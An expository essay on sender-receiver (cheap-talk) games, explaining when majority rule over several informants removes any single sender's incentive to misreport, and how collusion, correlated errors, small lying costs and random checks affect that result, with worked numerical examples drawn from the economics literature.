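# Majority rule over several informants: when no single one gains by misreporting, and when groups do

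## Why an informant misreports, and what asking several could change

A sender-receiver game is a model of advice. The sender observes a fact and submits a report. The receiver, who sees only the report, chooses an action that affects them both. Economists use such games to study how much a decision maker can learn from someone with a stake in the decision, such as a salesman or a lobbyist. With several senders, the receiver can follow majority rule, treating as true whatever more than half of them report. A single false report then rarely or never changes the outcome if all the other senders are truthful. Whether this is enough to make the senders honest depends on what they know, what they want and whether they can lie together.

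### A product that may be defective

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) introduces the problem with a customer considering a product that may be defective. The shopkeeper knows its condition but profits from a sale, so he might recommend it regardless of quality. A customer who would buy a sound product may therefore leave without buying.

Suppose the product is good or bad with probability one half each. Its quality, which the receiver wants to know, is called the state. Buying gives her +1 if the product is good and −2 if it is bad, and not buying gives her 0. The sender gains 1 from a sale whatever the quality. Without information, the receiver does not buy and earns 0, because buying would lose her 0.5 on average. With full information, she would buy only good products and earn 0.5 on average. She is willing to buy if she believes the product is good with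 probability at least 2/3, since at 2/3 the expected gain from a good product equals the expected loss from a bad one.

The standard way to predict what a lone sender will report is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only his own. (A player may still have another strategy that does equally well.) Suppose the receiver buys when she hears "good" and declines when she hears "bad". A shopkeeper with a bad product then gains 1 by saying "good" and 0 by saying "bad", so he says "good". He says the same about a good product. Hearing "good" therefore leaves the receiver's belief at one half, and she does better to ignore him, so there is no equilibrium in which she trusts his report.

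It also doesn't help if the shopkeeper tells the truth some of the time. In any equilibrium, let h be the highest probability of a purchase that any message can bring about. The shopkeeper wants h in both states, so he sends only messages that achieve it. If h is above zero, the receiver must believe, after every message she hears, that the product is good with probability at least 2/3. But her beliefs, averaged over those messages, must equal the one half she started with, which is impossible if each is at least 2/3. So h is zero and no sale takes place. The shopkeeper loses from his bias too, since he would sell the product half of the time if he could make honesty credible.

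Game theorists call this kind of communication "cheap talk", because sending a message carries no penalty and the receiver cannot check it. In a "babbling" equilibrium, the messages do not depend on the state. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, points out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that no better equilibrium exists when there are two actions and the sender always prefers the same one.

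That example is extreme. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding model of the field, covers the case where the sender's preferred action does depend on the state but differs somewhat from the receiver's. The sender then reveals only which interval the state lies in, and he can reveal more when the two parties' preferences are closer. Wolitzky works through a version in which the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants her action to match it, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. The most informative equilibrium with one round of talk has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", to which the receiver responds with 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who observes exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. The messages are credible because he is indifferent between them at that border.

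A sender whose preferences don't depend on the state can still sometimes convey information. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that such a sender gains credibility by degrading the information that serves him. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller with two goods can credibly report which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A shopkeeper with one product, whose customer either buys it or doesn't, has no such neutral fact to report.

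### Remedies that do not need a second sender

With a single shopkeeper, the receiver gains nothing from commitment, the ability to bind herself in advance to a rule for acting on reports. Nor does she gain from a mediator, a person or system that collects the reports and recommends an action by a fixed rule. Any rule attaches some probability of purchase to each possible report, and the shopkeeper picks the report with the highest probability whether the product is good or bad. The receiver therefore buys bad products as often as good ones, at an average loss of 0.5 per purchase.

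If the shopkeeper could commit instead, only he would benefit. Suppose he could bind himself to say "good" about every good product and about exactly half of the bad ones. After hearing "good", the receiver would believe the product is good with probability 2/3, just enough for her to buy it. He would make a sale three times out of four, and she would still earn 0 on average. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion.

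A guarantee does work, because if the shopkeeper promises to pay back 2 on a defective product, he loses 1 on balance by selling it and has no reason to recommend it. Geffner studies such promises, but they require someone to verify the state after the purchase and enforce the payment, and often nobody can.

Valsecchi (2008), in the survey *Learning from Experts*, remarks that the babbling result seems at odds with how widely people use experts. Valsecchi lists changes to the basic model that let more information through, including delegating the decision to the expert, repeated dealings, further rounds of conversation, and consulting more than one expert.

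### Why a second or third opinion might help

One reason to consult several people is that they may want different things. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, model a news source biased toward one action and then add a second with the opposite bias. Both can misreport, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria Sanesi and Vaccari select, the second source improves the receiver's decisions if its misreporting costs are high enough, because it restrains the first while distorting little itself. If those costs are low, it adds distortions of its own.

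That isn't possible in the product example, where every sender gains 1 from a sale. If ten shopkeepers all want to sell, none of them has an interest in exposing a bad product. Majority rule has to work differently, by taking away each sender's influence.

A sender is pivotal when his report decides the outcome, given what the others report. Among five senders under majority rule, one is pivotal only if the other four split two against two. If all four report "bad", the majority is "bad" whatever he reports. The lone shopkeeper is always pivotal, which is the only reason he is tempted to lie. The test for a rule is therefore whether any sender gains by a unilateral deviation, which means misreporting while all the others report truthfully. If none does, the rule is incentive compatible.

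*Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives the cleanest set-up. Every sender observes a randomly drawn state and reports to a mediator, who recommends one of two actions. The receiver then decides whether to follow the recommendation. With three or more senders, majority rule is incentive compatible for them. The receiver must also be willing to follow the recommendation, which she is if doing so gives her at least as much as the best action she could take without it. In the product example, that action gives her 0. The paper also informally describes truthful reporting as a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, but its formal definition does not require this and majority rule does not achieve it. If two of three senders contradict each other, the third decides the outcome, and a shopkeeper in that position will report whatever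 leads to a sale.

How much the receiver learns can also depend on whether she can commit to majority rule. If she cannot, she reads the tally and then does what seems best to her, and the senders anticipate that. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, analyses both kinds of receiver, who can learn very different amounts from the same senders. A receiver can also use several reports without following a plain majority. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2009), in *Aggregation of expert opinions*, let the decision maker distort some decisions to get informants to report truthfully, and find that slight distortions are enough when the informants' observations are accurate or when there are many informants.

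### Three meanings of "independent"

People who recommend asking several informants usually add that the informants should be independent. "Independent" can refer to at least three different conditions, and each bears differently on the case for majority rule.

The argument for majority rule works only if each sender chooses his report without any agreement with the others. If two of three shopkeepers agree to call a bad product good, they outvote the third and each gains 1. Arieli and colleagues warn that collusion is fairly easy on the Internet, where one person can also pose as several.

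In statistics, "independent" more often describes the senders' observations, or signals. Signals are conditionally independent if their errors are unrelated once the state is given. Keeping the senders apart does not guarantee this, because they may share a source of error. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) include common witness reports, a common methodology, and noise or heat in the room. Suppose each sender's accuracy, the probability that his own observation is correct, is 0.8 in either state, and for now that everyone is honest. A receiver who follows one report earns 0.2 on average. With three senders whose errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability 0.896 and she earns 0.344. If all three have read the same unreliable test result, the majority is right with probability 0.8 and she earns 0.2 again.

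Unrelated errors therefore help the decision, but they can also give a sender a reason to lie. Senders who share every error always agree when they are honest, so no single one of them is ever pivotal. Two honest senders with unrelated errors and an accuracy of 0.8 contradict each other 32 percent of the time, and a third sender who wants a sale can then gain by lying.

The last meaning is that the signals carry no information about one another. This differs from conditional independence, though the two are easily confused. The two senders just described are conditionally independent, yet they agree 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent for coin tosses, because both are looking at the same product. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give an example of signals that carry no information about one another. An intelligence agency knows that two suspects will meet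 if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each suspect, and what either agent sees gives no information about what the other sees.

The case for majority rule fails under this condition. Suppose three inspectors each examine a different part of a product, and each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, independently of the others. The receiver buys if at least two inspectors report a sound part. Even if the other two inspectors are honest, their reports split half of the time, whatever the third has found. If the third inspector's part is faulty, calling it sound raises the chance of a sale from 1/4 to 3/4, so an inspector who wants the sale has a reason to misreport, just as a lone sender would.

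Paying the inspectors to agree would not fix this. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) studies schemes that pay informants by comparing their reports with those of their peers. It notes that unless each informant's own signal changes what he expects the other to have seen, no mechanism can make truth-telling a strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every departure from the truth leaves the person who makes it worse off.

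### What proofs, experiments and records can establish

Most of what researchers know about majority rule over interested informants comes from mathematical proofs, which show what follows from given assumptions about payoffs, information and who can talk to whom. These proofs usually establish that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, which is weaker than predicting that people will be truthful. Sanesi and Vaccari, for example, prove in an appendix that three or more senders can report truthfully in equilibrium, but the proof does not show that this equilibrium is the only one or that it survives coordinated deviations, in which several senders depart from the truth together. In the product example, truthful reporting is not the only equilibrium. If two shopkeepers call everything good, the third cannot change the majority by being honest, so it is also an equilibrium for all three to call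 everything good, and the receiver then does best to ignore them.

A laboratory experiment can show which equilibrium people reach. The experimenter draws the state, hands out signals of known accuracy and sets the payoffs, so she can count every false report. She can also change the group size or the voting rule while keeping everything else the same. But her participants are usually strangers who play for an hour and for modest sums. Even if they rarely collude, professionals who have dealt with one another for years and stand to gain much more may collude more often.

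Records of working panels do cover such people, but often nobody outside the panel knows the true state. Suspiciously similar reports may then come from a shared bias, a shared mistake or an agreement to lie, and the reports alone may not be enough to tell which. Private messages or testimony sometimes settle the matter, but mostly in cases where somebody got caught, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often panels report honestly.

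## Proof for senders who all know the truth: three are enough

The simplest argument for majority rule assumes that every sender knows the state, so honest senders always agree. If only one of three or more senders lies, most of the reports are still identical and true. Arieli and colleagues use this observation in a proof that holds for any finite number of states and any sender preferences.

### The construction

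In the game, the senders report to a mediator, who recommends one of two actions to the receiver. Payoffs depend on the action and the true state, but not on the reports.

With three senders, the mediator treats as true the state that most of them report and recommends whatever is best for the receiver in that state. If senders 1 and 2 are honest, the mediator has two matching reports of the true state whatever sender 3 reports. The recommendation stays the same, so sender 3 cannot gain by lying, and the same holds for each of the others. If there are more than two possible states, all three reports could differ, but only if at least two senders lied, and the proof only needs to cover lies by a single sender. The argument holds whatever the senders want, whether they are shopkeepers who want a sale, competitors who want to prevent one, or a mixture.

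Once the mediator knows the state, he can follow any plan that sets the probability of each recommendation in each state, even if the plan is not the best one for the receiver. No single sender can interfere, so only the receiver can upset the plan, by ignoring his recommendations. Proposition 2 of the paper shows that, with at least three senders, a plan can be an equilibrium with truthful reports if and only if it gives the receiver, on average, at least as much as she could get by always taking the same action.

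The condition is necessary because a receiver who could do better by always buying, or by never buying, would do that instead. To show that it is also sufficient, suppose the plan meets it but the receiver would gain by disobeying one of the two recommendations, say by buying when the mediator advises against it. She would then always buy, which by assumption gives her no more than the plan does. The argument for the other recommendation is the same. This step works only with two actions, because with three, a receiver who disobeys one recommendation does not end up doing the same thing every time.

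It is enough for the proof to cover truthful reports. If the senders used coded or misleading messages in some other equilibrium, the mediator could instead ask them for the true state and translate it into those messages himself, and the outcome would be the same.

In the product example, let g be the probability that the receiver buys when the product is good, and b the probability that she buys when it is bad. She earns 0.5g − b on average and could get 0 by never buying, so she will follow any plan in which b is at most half of g. One such plan is to recommend all the good products and none of the bad ones, which gives the receiver and each shopkeeper 0.5. Another is to recommend all the good products and half of the bad ones, which gives each shopkeeper 0.75 and the receiver 0. Three shopkeepers with a mediator can reach this second result, the Bayesian persuasion outcome, without binding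 themselves in advance, as a lone shopkeeper would have to.

So even when the senders are honest, whether the receiver benefits depends on who designs the mediator's plan. A platform that takes a commission on sales might well prefer the second plan. Arieli and colleagues write that the senders themselves "have no bargaining power".

### Two senders: a disagreement does not show who lied

Suppose there are only two senders, a shopkeeper who always wants a sale and a competitor who always wants to prevent one. The shopkeeper reports "good" and the competitor reports "bad". One of them is lying, but the mediator cannot tell which, so he has to respond the same way whichever one it is.

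Let s be the chance of a sale after that pair of reports. If the product is bad, the shopkeeper is the liar. He has no reason to lie only if s is no higher than the chance of a sale when both report "bad". If the product is good, the competitor is the liar, and he has no reason to lie only if s is no lower than the chance of a sale when both report "good". Together, these conditions mean that a good product can sell no more often than a bad one. No receiver would buy on those terms, so there are no sales. A third informed sender solves this problem, because the mediator would see two reports of "good" when the product is good and two of "bad" when it is bad.

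Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022) prove the general rule for two informed senders and two actions in *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)*. If one sender wants the receiver to buy in some state A, and the other wants her not to buy in some state B, then the receiver must be at least as likely to buy in A as in B. Any plan that satisfies all such conditions and that the receiver is willing to follow can be an equilibrium.

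Two senders can still be useful under the rule. If two shopkeepers always want her to buy, the rule does not restrict the plan, and the mediator can advise against buying whenever their reports differ. A shopkeeper who lies about a bad product then gets no sale, and one who lies about a good product loses the sale he would have had. But the mediator has to know what both shopkeepers want, even if they want the same thing. If both earn a bonus for clearing defective stock, and so want a sale only when the product is bad, the rule requires bad products to sell at least as often as good ones. Three such senders could still report truthfully under majority rule.

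Evidence also helps the receiver. Sanesi and Vaccari find that when two senders with opposite biases can prove what the state is, the receiver makes the right choice in every equilibrium. The shopkeeper proves that the product is good when it is, and otherwise the competitor proves that it is bad. In the cases that follow, neither sender can prove anything.

### What economists have done with two senders

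Most work on two senders uses the setting of Crawford and Sobel, in which the receiver chooses a number and each sender wants it somewhat higher or lower than she does. The difference is the sender's bias. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let two experts speak one after the other and find that the receiver never learns everything from a single round. Consulting both experts always helps her if their biases are opposite, but never if they are in the same direction. With opposite biases, she can learn everything if there is a further round of rebuttal.

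Krishna and Morgan also noticed, as *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) recounts, that two senders who both want a higher number can reveal everything if they report at the same time and the receiver acts on the lower report. If one honestly reports 5, the other cannot raise the action by reporting 6, and reporting 4 would only lower it. If they speak in turn, the first can say 6, and the second, who also prefers 6 to 5, has no reason to correct him. Simultaneous reports are reliable only if the senders cannot talk beforehand, since otherwise they could agree to say 6.

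Opposite biases are harder to deal with. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that two senders with opposite biases can reveal everything if and only if the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the length of the range of states. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1, and one sender wants the action 0.3 lower than the receiver does while the other wants it 0.3 higher. Suppose also that the first reports 0 and the second reports 0.1. If the truth is 0.1, the first has lied, and to deter him the receiver must avoid every action between −0.5 and 0.1, all of which he prefers to 0.1. If the truth is 0, the second has lied, and she must avoid every action between 0 and 0.6. She therefore has to choose an action such as 0.8, although both senders reported a state close to 0. With biases of 0.6 each, the two intervals would cover the whole range,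 and no action could deter both senders.

The receiver could threaten to choose 0.8 if she could commit herself, but otherwise she must somehow believe, on hearing 0 and 0.1, that the state is 0.8. Battaglini calls such equilibria "just a theoretical possibility" and shows how easily they fail. If each expert has even a tiny chance of observing an unrelated number instead of the state, reports will sometimes differ without anyone lying. The receiver then has to interpret the difference sensibly, and at least one expert gains by shading his report. In one dimension, this rules out every equilibrium in which both experts simply report what they observe, whatever their biases.

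Battaglini's own solution needs a decision with at least two dimensions. Suppose a council must decide how much to spend on roads and how much on schools. One adviser wants more for roads but agrees with the council about schools, and the other wants more for schools but agrees about roads. The council asks the first only about schools and the second only about roads. Each then influences only the number on which he agrees with the council, so honesty is strictly best for him. Their answers also cannot contradict each other, so the council never has to work out who lied. The solution still works when the biases match the subjects less neatly, as long as they do not lie along the same line, because the council can then find other combinations of the two numbers to ask about. In the version published in 2002, Battaglini stresses that the size of the conflict does not matter.

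This solution assumes no limits on what the receiver may choose. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, consider a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would ask the left-wing analyst about military spending and the right-wing analyst about education spending. But the two amounts they report can add up to more than the whole budget, and then she again cannot tell who lied.

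For a bounded set of states, Ambrus and Takahashi prove that two senders can reveal everything, however large their biases, if and only if some state is the worst for both. This state lies as far as possible in the direction opposite to each sender's bias, and the receiver can choose it whenever the reports conflict. In the budget example, it is spending everything on healthcare. A disc has no corners, so no point on it is worst for two senders whose biases point in different directions. On a disc of radius 1, two such senders can reveal everything only if neither bias is larger than 1.

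It would be unreasonable to cut all spending on education and the military because two analysts' figures differ by a rounding error. Meyer and colleagues show that where a severe punishment works against senders with arbitrarily large biases, a mild one does too. In the budget example, the policymaker can give education and the military the lower of the two amounts reported for each, and leave the rest to healthcare. Small differences between the reports then have small effects on the budget. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, show that senders who make mistaken observations can still reveal almost everything, provided the range of states is large compared with the biases. They divide the range into many small cells with two-digit labels and ask each sender for one digit. A false digit moves the action so far away that a sender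 with a moderate bias does not want to send it.

All these methods require the receiver to know something about the senders' biases or the shape of the problem, but majority rule with three fully informed senders requires neither.

### A lone liar loses nothing

The three-sender proof shows that a lone liar gains nothing, but he loses nothing either. If the product is bad and the other two shopkeepers say so, the third earns 0 whether he says "good" or "bad", so honesty and lying are both best responses for him.

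This matters more because honesty is never better for a shopkeeper than misreporting. Suppose the product is bad and the receiver buys if at least two of the three reports are "good". The third shopkeeper then earns the following:

| Reports of the other two | He reports "bad" | He reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "bad" | 0 | 0 |
| One "good", one "bad" | 0 | 1 |
| Both "good" | 1 | 1 |

Saying "good" is never worse than telling the truth and is better in one case, so in game theorists' terms it weakly dominates the truth. When the product is good, "good" is the truth and, for the same reasons, the shopkeeper's best report. So as long as the receiver follows the majority, a shopkeeper who always says "good" does at least as well as an honest one, whatever the other two do.

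The honest equilibrium therefore requires the third shopkeeper to be certain that the other two will report correctly. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of mistakenly calling a bad product "good". They then split with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 percent, and the third shopkeeper can turn each split into a sale by saying "good". He loses nothing by lying in the other cases, so he should lie. The same is true for any error rate above zero. A larger panel reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. With five senders, one of them is pivotal only if exactly two of the other four make a mistake, which happens about 0.06 percent of the time at the same error rate.

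Even without mistakes, the senders may settle on a different equilibrium from the start. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) describes a board that pays two analysts only if their reports on demand agree. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is both analysts always reporting high demand, or both always reporting low demand. Under majority rule, it is likewise an equilibrium for all three shopkeepers to call everything good.

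Three shopkeepers gain from the equilibrium in which they all call everything good only if the receiver has committed to following the majority. They then sell every product and earn 1 each, compared with 0.5 if they are honest, while the receiver loses 0.5 on average. If she has not committed, she stops listening and they earn nothing. They would then be better off in the honest equilibrium, but that alone does not ensure that they reach it.

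### A small cost of lying

A sender who loses even a little by lying is no longer indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Sanesi and Vaccari make this point in their appendix on three or more senders, who all observe the state and report to the receiver without a mediator. As in their model with two news sources, a sender loses nothing by telling the truth and loses more by telling a bigger lie. The reasons may be reputational, legal or technological.

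The receiver is not committed to majority rule, so the proof has to specify what she believes when the reports differ. Sanesi and Vaccari assume that her beliefs are "unilaterally consistent", meaning that if all the reports but one name the same state, she is certain that this is the true state. The definition makes sense only with three or more senders, because when there are two and they disagree, each of the two states is named by all the reports but one.

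When every sender is honest, the receiver learns the state and takes the action that is best for her. If one sender changes his report, the others' reports still match, so she believes them and takes the same action. His lie therefore only reduces his own payoff by the cost of lying, which makes honesty strictly better for him, however small that cost is and whatever he wants the receiver to do.

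In the product example, let c be the amount a sender loses by calling a bad product good. A lone liar ends up with −c instead of 0. If the others sometimes make mistakes, c must exceed his chance of swinging the vote, because a sale earns him 1. At an error rate of 1 percent, c must be above about 0.02 in a panel of three and about 0.0006 in a panel of five. Both are small compared with the gain from a sale, so modest penalties or a mild dislike of lying could be enough.

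A cost of lying also removes the equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everyone. Sanesi and Vaccari point out that a sender whom the receiver ignores gains nothing by lying, so he tells the truth to avoid the cost, and ignoring him is then a mistake.

But a cost of lying doesn't make honesty the only equilibrium if the receiver is committed to following the majority. Suppose the product is bad, c is 0.1, and two of the three shopkeepers say "good" while the third tells the truth. The receiver buys. Each liar earns 0.9 and would earn 0 if he told the truth, since the majority would then say "bad". The honest one earns 1 and would lose 0.1 by lying too. So none of them gains by changing his report. A receiver who was not committed to the majority, and who knew of this pattern, would take a split vote as a sign that the product is bad and decline to buy.

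The assumption about beliefs is also somewhat doubtful. If two shopkeepers say "good" and one says "bad", unilateral consistency requires the receiver to conclude that the product is good. She must then believe that one shopkeeper paid to prevent a sale he wanted, when it seems more likely that the other two lied. The equilibrium in this example does not depend on that belief, because no shopkeeper wants to call a good product bad, whatever she would conclude from it. It depends on what she believes after one "good" and two "bad", where the assumption is quite natural. When the senders' interests are unknown or opposed, the assumption matters after either kind of split.

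The proof does not show that the truthful equilibrium is the only one, nor does it rule out coordinated deviations. Two shopkeepers who lie together about a bad product would still gain 1 − c each. Sanesi and Vaccari also leave open whether the truthful equilibrium would pass the test they use elsewhere in the paper to select among equilibria. That test requires the receiver to respond to small changes in each sender's report, but the truthful equilibrium works because she ignores any single report that differs from the rest.

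## Proofs for senders who can be mistaken: how large the group must be

Honest senders who sometimes make mistakes can split evenly, so majority rule leaves each sender some influence. The amount depends on the senders' accuracy and the size of the group.

### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose n = 2m + 1 senders each observe a two-valued state with accuracy p, and their errors are unrelated once the state is given. One of them considers lying while the other 2m report honestly. He is pivotal if exactly m of the others are right and m are wrong. Any particular set of m senders is right, and the rest wrong, with probability p^m (1 − p)^m. There are C(2m, m) such sets, the number of ways to choose m people out of 2m. The probability that he is pivotal is therefore

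C(2m, m) p^m (1 − p)^m.

An even split contains equal numbers of correct and false reports whether the product is good or bad, so this probability is the same in both cases. The table gives it for several group sizes, along with the probability that an honest majority is right.

| Senders | Pivotal, p = 0.8 | Majority right, p = 0.8 | Pivotal, p = 0.6 | Majority right, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
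| 3 | 0.32 | 0.896 | 0.48 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.026 | 0.988 | 0.20 | 0.753 |
| 21 | 0.0020 | 0.999 | 0.12 | 0.826 |
| 31 | 0.00018 | 0.9999 | 0.078 | 0.872 |
| 101 | less than 0.0000001 | above 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.98 |

The majority columns illustrate Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, state it in three parts. If each juror is independently right with probability above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, its accuracy rises with the number of jurors, and that accuracy approaches certainty as the number grows without limit. The theorem assumes that jurors report what they have observed and want the same thing, so it does not establish whether a biased sender will be honest.

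The pivot probability depends heavily on the senders' accuracy, p. In a large group, adding two senders multiplies it by roughly 4p(1 − p), which is 0.64 when p is 0.8 but 0.96 when p is 0.6. If the senders are only guessing, the factor is 1 and the probability falls much more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of n. Among 101 guessing senders, each is still pivotal 8 percent of the time. Their pivot probabilities add up to about 8, compared with 1 under a dictator. *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018) notes that no voting rule gives a higher total than majority rule. Majority rule is therefore not especially good in itself at limiting influence, but it does so here because well-informed honest senders rarely split evenly.

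### A smaller gain from lying is still a gain

For a shopkeeper who gains 1 from a sale, the average gain from lying about a defect equals the pivot probability. With an accuracy of 0.8, this gain is 0.002 for 21 senders and almost zero for 101. It is always positive, so no group is large enough to make honesty the better choice.

That requires the sender to lose something by lying or gain something by being honest, and this loss or gain must exceed the pivot probability times what he gains by swinging the decision. The cost of lying discussed above is one example. If that cost is 1 percent of the profit on a sale, 15 senders are enough when their accuracy is 0.8, but 103 are needed when it is 0.6.

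Some proofs show only that truth-telling is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that anyone who departs from it can gain at most a tiny amount. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) designs a voting mechanism for which this gain is exponentially small. Whether that is good enough depends on what else the voters care about. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) observes that a related technique, limiting each person's influence, makes the gain from lying arbitrarily small but makes the gain from telling the truth equally small.

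The technique is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result of a calculation. McSherry and Talwar had used it to design mechanisms in which nobody can gain much by lying. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that every strategy in these mechanisms is nearly optimal, so telling the truth may have no advantage, and lying can even be the better strategy in every case.

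A gain matters even if it arises only in a rare tie. As Han and colleagues recount, Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that a strategic voter should reason as if the others were tied, because his vote makes no difference otherwise. If he has nothing else at stake, he will always vote according to what he would gain in a tie.

If senders have something else at stake, even something trivial, it can determine what they report, and it may not favour honesty. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers experts who vote on an innovation and also care slightly about their own esteem. If there is any chance that the method producing their information is wrong, a large enough committee always rejects the innovation, whatever its members have learned and however little they care about esteem.

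Nissim and colleagues use a lottery to offset the gain from lying. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each participant then enters whichever of the two he prefers. Someone might falsely rank his second choice last to make sure his first is funded. Most of the time, the government picks a pair at random, with better odds for pairs that suit the reported preferences, so no single report has much effect. Occasionally it picks a pair without looking at the reports and, instead of letting people choose, assigns each person to whichever of the two he claimed to prefer, so a liar may end up in the one he likes less. Honesty is the best strategy if a liar's expected loss from these assignments is at least as large as the most he could gain by lying the rest of the time.

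This works well in large groups because the government can hold each person to his own report at the same time. Nissim and colleagues contrast it with letting a randomly chosen person dictate the outcome, where each participant's incentive to be honest shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A receiver who must make a single decision for everyone, such as whether to buy a product, cannot give each person a separate assignment.

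### Informational size

The pivot probability applies to a yes-or-no vote. *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2002) introduces informational size, a more general measure of how much one person's report matters. The paper studies an economy in which people know different things about the value of goods. Getting people to reveal what they know normally conflicts with arranging trades that leave no gains unused. The paper shows that this conflict becomes arbitrarily small when everyone's informational size is small enough.

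A person's informational size measures how far he could shift an observer's beliefs about the state by misreporting when everyone else is honest. It is the smallest number ε such that, whatever he has observed and whichever lie he tells, the probability of shifting those beliefs by more than ε is at most ε. The shift is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the states. With two equally likely states and senders with an accuracy of 0.8, informational size is 0.37 for three senders and 0.029 for 21.

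A person can be very well informed and still be informationally small, if the others know much the same things. McLean and Postlewaite's 1999 working version gives an example with three sellers, who each know something about whether a good's value is high or low. All three want the high price. Each reports "high" or "low", and the majority sets the price. A seller who agrees with the majority receives 22 if the majority reports "high" and 6 if it reports "low". A seller who disagrees receives 1 less in either case.

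Suppose a seller has observed a low value and considers saying "high". He gains 16 if the other two disagree with each other, gains 1 if both say "high", and loses 1 if both say "low". If the two values are equally likely and each seller's accuracy is 0.99, the other two almost always say "low", and he loses 0.64 on average by lying. At an accuracy of 0.95, they disagree often enough that he gains 0.71 on average. The break-even accuracy is about 97 percent, so a penalty of 1 deters lying over a price difference of 16 only if the sellers are almost always right. Tuning such payments does not always help. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) finds accuracies and group sizes for which no ratio of reward to penalty works in its scheme.

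### The commander and her field officers

Often the receiver cannot pay for agreement. Gerardi and colleagues show that she can use the decision itself as the reward. Their example is a commander who wants to attack if the enemy is weak and hold back if it is strong. Her field officers have a good idea of the enemy's strength, but they may exaggerate it to get more troops or stay out of battle.

The commander asks each officer whether the enemy is weak or strong and which action he wants her to take. Most of the time she follows the majority, attacking if most officers say "weak". With a small probability she instead picks one officer at random and compares his report on the enemy with the majority's. If the two reports match, she takes the action he asked for. Otherwise, she chooses an action at random.

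An officer who expects the others to be honest might change the majority by lying, but lying also makes him more likely to disagree with it and to lose the chance of getting his way if she picks him. When the officers' observations are very accurate, the majority is almost never close, so a small probability of checking is enough to deter him from lying.

Proposition 1 of the paper applies to a fixed group of at least three senders. For any margin of error, however small, there is a level of accuracy short of perfection above which the commander can get truthful reports while distorting her preferred decision by less than that margin on average. Her preferred rule need not be a majority vote. For example, if she wants to attack only when she is nearly certain that the enemy is weak, a single dissenting report could stop her. In the proof, she therefore treats a lone dissenter as if he had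 agreed with the rest.

Proposition 2 covers the case where the number of officers grows but their observations get no better. It also allows more than two states, as long as each state produces a different pattern of observations. For any margin of error, the commander can again get truthful reports with a distortion below that margin if the group is large enough.

This result is less obvious because each officer's reward for honesty also shrinks as the group grows. If the commander checks somebody with total probability λ, she checks any particular officer with probability λ/n, so his reward is proportional to 1/n. The proof works because his influence shrinks faster. With an accuracy of 0.8, close to 80 percent of a large group will report "weak" if the enemy is weak, and close to 20 percent if it is strong. The commander treats every result near 80 percent as showing a weak enemy. One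 officer can move the share by only 1/n, so his report matters only if the share falls right at the edge of that range. The probability of this falls exponentially with the size of the group. The proof needs it only to fall below 1/n² eventually, because doubling the group then halves his reward but cuts the limit on his influence to a quarter.

Comparing each report with the majority does not always work as a test for less accurate officers. Suppose that the enemy is weak nine times out of ten and that an officer with an accuracy of 0.8 sees signs of strength. He should still believe that the enemy is weak with probability 0.69. He therefore expects most of his colleagues to say "weak", and the test gives him a reason to say so too. In the mechanism for Proposition 2, an officer's chance of a reward depends on his report and on which state the reports as a whole point to. Gerardi and colleagues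 set these chances so that he does best by reporting what he saw, even if he expects to be in the minority.

### How much checking is enough

A simplified case shows the sizes involved. The enemy is weak or strong with equal probability, and every officer has an accuracy of 0.8. Avoiding battle is worth 1 to each officer. The commander checks an officer with a total probability of 0.05, and when she acts at random, she tosses a coin.

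Suppose an officer has seen a weak enemy and considers reporting "strong". In the 95 percent of cases where the commander follows the majority, lying gains him 1 if he is pivotal. With 21 officers, the chance that he is pivotal is about 0.0020, so his expected gain is 0.95 × 0.0020, or about 0.0019. The commander checks him with probability 0.05/21. An honest report then agrees with the majority about 80 percent of the time and a false one about 20 percent, so lying lowers his chance of agreeing by about 0.6. Agreeing is worth 1/2 to him, because agreement guarantees that there is no battle while disagreement leaves it to the coin. His expected loss from lying is therefore about (0.05/21) × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.0007. This is less than the gain, so he lies. With 31 officers, he would gain 0.00017 by lying and lose 0.00048, so he tells the truth.

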